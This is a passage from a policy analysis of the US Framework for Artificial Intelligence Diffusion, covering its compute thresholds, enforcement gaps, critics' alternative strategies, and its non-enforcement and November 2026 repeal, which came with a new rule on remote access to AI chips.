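The threshold became outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. The Center for a New American Security's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a threshold meant to catch the same level of capability would have had to drop to about a seventh of its original value in the 23 months after January 2025, from 10^26 to about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. The framework's only automatic adjustment went in the opposite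 direction, exempting more closed models as published models grew.

More efficient training methods also weaken the chip limits as a barrier to training. If H100s run at 40% of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, the 50,000 chips allowed under a country cap could perform 10^26 operations in about two months. A buyer with 5,100 H100s, collected through the exception for small orders, would need about 19 months. But that buyer could train a good model with 3 × 10^25 operations in under six months if it had developed or copied the necessary methods.

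Lowering the threshold would also have brought in many ordinary models. BIS could instead have tried to measure capability directly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), discussed one possible measure, pretraining loss, which is based on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, so a developer could greatly improve a model without changing its score.

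The objection therefore holds against the control on model weights, and no single new threshold would have answered it for long. It is weaker against the chip limits, because a country's total compute still restricts how widely it can use its models, as Heim argued in April 2025.

### Could BIS have enforced it?

BIS, a small agency, would have had to track chips in well over a hundred countries while getting much of its information from the companies it was regulating, and Patel and colleagues doubted that it could. Developers would have had to decide for themselves whether their models fell under the control, although some of the operations involved had no established counting method. The exception for small orders was a bigger gap. BIS counted purchases by parent company, but smugglers can hide who the parent is, so ten shell companies with no visible connection could have imported 17,000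 H100s a year. Huawei had already used networks of shell companies to buy chips and chipmaking tools.

Glueck pointed out that FedRAMP High, the security standard that VEUs had to meet, requires data centres to be in places under US jurisdiction, so by his count no data centre abroad complied with it. BIS would have had to waive that requirement for VEUs to operate outside US jurisdiction. Glueck blamed such mistakes on the lack of consultation with industry. He proposed withdrawing the rule and starting again with public comments, which would also have suited Oracle.

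CSIS saw the caps as a response to weak enforcement. BIS could not monitor every data centre, so it tried to reduce the number of chips that might end up in China. A cap can do this even without inspections, provided exporters obey it. CSIS also thought that the time saved on licences could go into enforcement, and recommended automated tracking of chip deployments.

The objection is strong for small orders but weaker for VEUs, which had valuable businesses to lose and had to let inspectors into their sites. A later, narrower US rule, which Tanner describes in *US tightens AI chip exports to data centres in SEA and Brazil*, aims to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. BIS has far fewer places to watch under this rule, but smugglers and their customers also know which countries to avoid.

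### What critics proposed instead

The framework assumed that compute was decisive for AI, that the United States and its partners controlled the supply, and that Washington could set the terms of access alone. A month before BIS published the framework, Winter-Levy drew on dozens of interviews in the United States, the Gulf and India to describe three strategies that American officials were considering.

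Under a strategy of control, only a small group of allies would have the most advanced chips and models. Its supporters, many of them in national security, expect AI to become enormously powerful within a few years, so they think even a short lead is worth the drawbacks. This strategy rests on the same three assumptions as the framework. But it would limit large data centres in places like the Gulf more tightly than the framework does, because the host government could steal a model or seize the building.

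A strategy of diffusion would spread American AI abroad as fast as possible. Chipmakers, Meta and several venture capital firms favoured versions of it, and all stood to gain from more sales or fewer controls. Supporters also have a serious argument that if AI spreads slowly through the economy, as electricity did, a country benefits more from using it widely than from briefly denying it to others. They accept that the United States leads in chips but doubt that the lead will last, so they want to win customers before it ends. Of the three strategies, only this one rejects the framework's aim of rationing compute, and much of the disagreement is over how soon AI will transform the world.

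Under a strategy of leverage, the United States would trade access to its chips for concessions. Winter-Levy names Heim among those who wanted to use this leverage to spread security and safety standards. The framework's VEU conditions and agreements between governments followed the same idea, but its uniform caps left less room to bargain. The strategy depends heavily on judging correctly how scarce American chips are, because if the United States asks for too much, it loses the deal and perhaps the partner.

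In July 2025, CNAS accepted the framework's assumptions about compute and American supply but proposed replacing worldwide caps with partnerships. The United States and its closest allies would still train the most advanced models, while other partners would get enough compute for less demanding work. CNAS named Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as priorities, all Tier 2 countries. It also wanted to offer partners useful AI applications so they would feel less need for leading data centres of their own. This plan keeps the framework's division between leading and other countries, and it could cause some of the same resentment. But a negotiated limit is easier to accept than a published one, particularly if it comes with investment.

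In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues proposed a coalition, dropping the framework's assumption that Washington can act alone. They suggest that a more durable version of the framework would give coalition members preferential access to chips on terms negotiated with them. They also sort countries differently, treating India, a Tier 2 country under the framework, as a valuable potential member because it is a democracy that is rapidly adding power plants. They would cooperate with the Gulf states but avoid relying on them, partly because Iran struck two of Amazon's data centres in the Emirates in March 2026.

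They argue that access to chips isn't enough to attract data centres. Australia, Italy and South Korea were all in Tier 1, yet none had a major AI cluster known to be operating when the paper came out. Faster permits and grid connections would help such countries more than a better tier would. Negotiating a coalition would also take time, and delays can damage relations. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that while Washington and Abu Dhabi worked out terms for Microsoft's deal with G42, China cited the delays as proof that the United States was an unreliable partner.

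## What happened to the framework after January 2025?

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion remained US law for 22 months, but BIS never enforced its main requirements. In May 2025 BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule, a decision it could have reversed at any time. It did not repeal the rule until 19 November 2026, so for 18 months exporters had to work out which parts of the text still mattered.

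### The May 2025 announcement

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it, the Commerce Department announced that BIS would rescind the framework and issue a replacement later. Officials were not to enforce the rule in the meantime. Commerce called the policies behind it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". According to Kharon, a company that researches trade and sanctions risks, Commerce also objected that the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Critics had made the same point about Poland and other allies outside Tier 1.

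Commerce issued two versions of the press release that differed by one word. Commerce "announced" a rescission on the web page and "initiated" one in the PDF, which was dated a day earlier. The difference matters because an agency normally has to issue a new regulation to repeal an old one. Commerce later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, that it had only begun this process and that the framework would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was finished (GAO, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026).

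BIS issued three pieces of guidance alongside the announcement. In one, it warned that anyone using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models, risked breaking US export controls. The penalties included fines, loss of export privileges and prison, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The other two covered the use of American chips to train Chinese AI models and the methods smugglers use to divert chips.

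Kharon concluded that the administration was focusing more narrowly on China. Kharon expected that exporters would have to look for hidden Chinese owners and check customers' assurances about how they would use the chips. Without the framework's caps, the controls depended much more on exporters noticing problems.

Nobody outside the government knew what the replacement would look like. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, listed several possibilities. BIS could adopt a stricter worldwide licensing system without tiers, drop the exceptions for small quantities, or give up on a worldwide system and target smuggling hotspots such as Southeast Asia. The last of these was close to what happened.

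### The Gulf deals

On the day of the announcement, President Trump was in Riyadh, where Nvidia said it would sell 18,000 GB300 chips to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. By CSIS's conversion, these would supply as much compute as about 68,000 H100s, more than the framework's cap for all ordinary buyers in Saudi Arabia. That week Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there.

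The first large approvals were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, or about 133,000 H100s, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The framework would have allowed them similar quantities if they had been National VEUs, with limits of 100,000 H100s each at the end of 2025 and 170,000 by the second quarter of 2026.

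The reported Emirati total would have far exceeded the framework's limits. If all the chips were GB300s, the American companies' share would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in a single year. To stay within the framework's 7% limit, those companies would have needed more than 21 million H100-equivalents worldwide combined.

Janet Egan had expected the Trump administration to rely on bilateral deals of this kind. Such deals gave the administration more room to bargain than a uniform cap, since it could offer the Emirates a lot and a less important country nothing. But other governments could no longer read the terms in a published regulation. Heim had similarly described the earlier negotiations over Microsoft's project with G42 as a matter of separate licences and private terms.

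### A rule in force but not enforced

BIS tried once to replace the framework in early 2026. It sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had earlier described the project as rescinding "portions" of the framework and creating a more streamlined way to deploy American AI abroad.

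In the meantime, BIS relaxed a control that the framework had kept. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 has about the same processing performance as the H100 but more memory.

Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned whether BIS could simply stop enforcing a regulation. In November 2025 she asked GAO whether the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Under that law, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure to reject it.

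Commerce argued that the press release was only a first step and merely told the public how it would use its discretion. It relied on a test that courts use to decide whether an agency's action is final enough to sue over. GAO replied in May 2026 that this test was about lawsuits, not congressional oversight. GAO accepted that the planned repeal was not yet final, since Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to complete it. But it concluded that the order to stop enforcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress, because the order applied to every exporter, had no draft or comment period, and suspended licensing and reporting duties that were still legally in effect.

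GAO was right that the order had the practical effect of a repeal. But GAO's decision didn't make BIS enforce the framework, and exporters were no better off. Pillsbury said they had to base compliance decisions on risk. A company could send 60,000 H100s to a customer in Poland without the licence the framework's text required, but only if it trusted BIS not to start enforcing the framework.

### The guidance of 31 May 2026

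A more serious uncertainty concerned Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Under the 2023 controls, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia but not to an ordinary Malaysian company.

For the most powerful chips, BIS used the framework to move the older restriction on Chinese subsidiaries from the section on restricted users into the new worldwide licence requirement. BIS then announced that it would not enforce the framework. As a result, the restriction for those chips existed only in a provision that BIS had apparently told everyone to ignore.

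On 31 May 2026, BIS explained in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the restriction was older than the framework and had continued to apply. Its policy of non-enforcement covered only what the framework had added.

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) likewise treated this as confirmation that the 2023 requirement remained in full force. By contrast, *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, from the news outlet NTD, described the administration as having left the door open for a year and reported that it was unclear how many chips had gone through.

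BIS has the better legal argument, because it never said it was abandoning the 2023 restriction. But an exporter could easily have misunderstood, and BIS took more than a year to clear the matter up. The guidance allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres that already had the chips to keep using and servicing them until further notice. BIS didn't define the term, so an operator with Chinese owners couldn't be certain that it qualified.

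### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

Commerce's authority over exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it decide which items need a licence. BIS had used the same authority for the framework's control on model weights, which applied to any closed model above a published threshold of training operations and restricted where companies could send copies of the weights. Under that control, Anthropic could have kept the weights in its own data centres and continued serving customers in most of the world. The June action instead cut off access to two specific models from one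 company.

It is also hard to reconcile with BIS's long-standing view of software. As Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes, BIS had held that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners remotely use a program running on an American server, as long as they can't download the program and don't receive any code or controlled technology. A customer who asks Claude questions normally receives answers, not the model's weights.

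### Why remote access became the main concern

BIS had taken a similar view of rented computing power, concluding in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls. It reaffirmed this in 2014, long before anyone was renting thousands of AI chips to train a model. As Wiley explains, a data centre could therefore give a Chinese company remote use of chips that would have needed a licence to be shipped to China. The May 2026 guidance didn't change this, since it dealt only with companies receiving the chips themselves.

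Heim had pointed to this gap in January 2025. Later that year Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill, which passed the House, to extend export controls to remote access. He argued that China was using the cloud to sidestep restrictions on physical chips.

A scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, then made the issue urgent. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. The new rule came out days later. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the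 first policy response to the scandal.

### The repeal and the new rule

BIS released an interim final rule in mid-November 2026, which took effect when it was published on 19 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the press release from BIS (2026). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

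The rule formally repealed most of the framework. BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement, the country caps, the exception for small orders and the VEU scheme for data centres (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter). BIS also removed the control on model weights, including the provision that covered models trained abroad on American chips.

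BIS kept two parts of the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One is the exception for chips passing through private companies' factories and warehouses. The other is the worldwide reach of its rules over chips made abroad with American technology.

Gayed calls the repeal one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy. BIS had let exporters ignore the caps since May 2025, so this description is reasonable only on paper. For several countries, the repeal brought stricter rules than they had faced in practice. BIS restored the 2023 licence requirements, which covered the Gulf states, and added new ones for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It judged that these five "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and will consider applications case by case. Poland is again free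 of licence requirements, as both it and Brazil were before the framework.

Companies headquartered in the United States don't need a licence for chips they use in the five countries, though exporters must report the sales to BIS. The framework had also favoured American cloud companies, but it offered Universal VEU status to companies from partner countries too. Under the new rule, Oracle can expand in Malaysia without the 7% limit it had complained about, while a Japanese competitor needs a licence for its chips there.

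The rule's main new requirement applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. That is about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s, which would fill about three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The framework had restricted renting mainly when the customer would train a very large model, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to reach that threshold. The new limit therefore covers customers using far less compute than frontier developers, including those who only want to run finished models.

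Morrison Foerster describes several provisions against evasion:

- BIS adds up the compute in linked data centres, meaning sites that share work and data over a network as a single system.
- The licence requirement can apply when an operator that bought chips for permitted customers later turns them over to Chinese ones, even if that operator was not part of the original sale.
- Building the chips into a foreign-made product does not free them from control, however small the American share of the product.

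BIS also made it harder for chip factories to treat advanced chips from unapproved designers as not subject to export controls. The change addresses the route Huawei had used to obtain its dies from TSMC.

The rule follows Heim's argument more closely than the framework did in one respect, because it governs who uses the computing power as well as who holds the chips. But it is less effective at detecting who those users are. Under the framework, validated end users (VEUs) had to file reports and admit inspectors. Under the new rule, whether a licence is required depends on what the exporter knows, and a Chinese customer can conceal its identity by using a shell company. Data centres serving companies from embargoed countries do have to identify their end users, which should help if the information is truthful.

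Data centres that were already providing more than the permitted amount have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". It is unclear how far BIS can penalise them for arrangements that its own opinions had allowed. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, and suggests that companies raise concerns before public comments close on 19 January. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).
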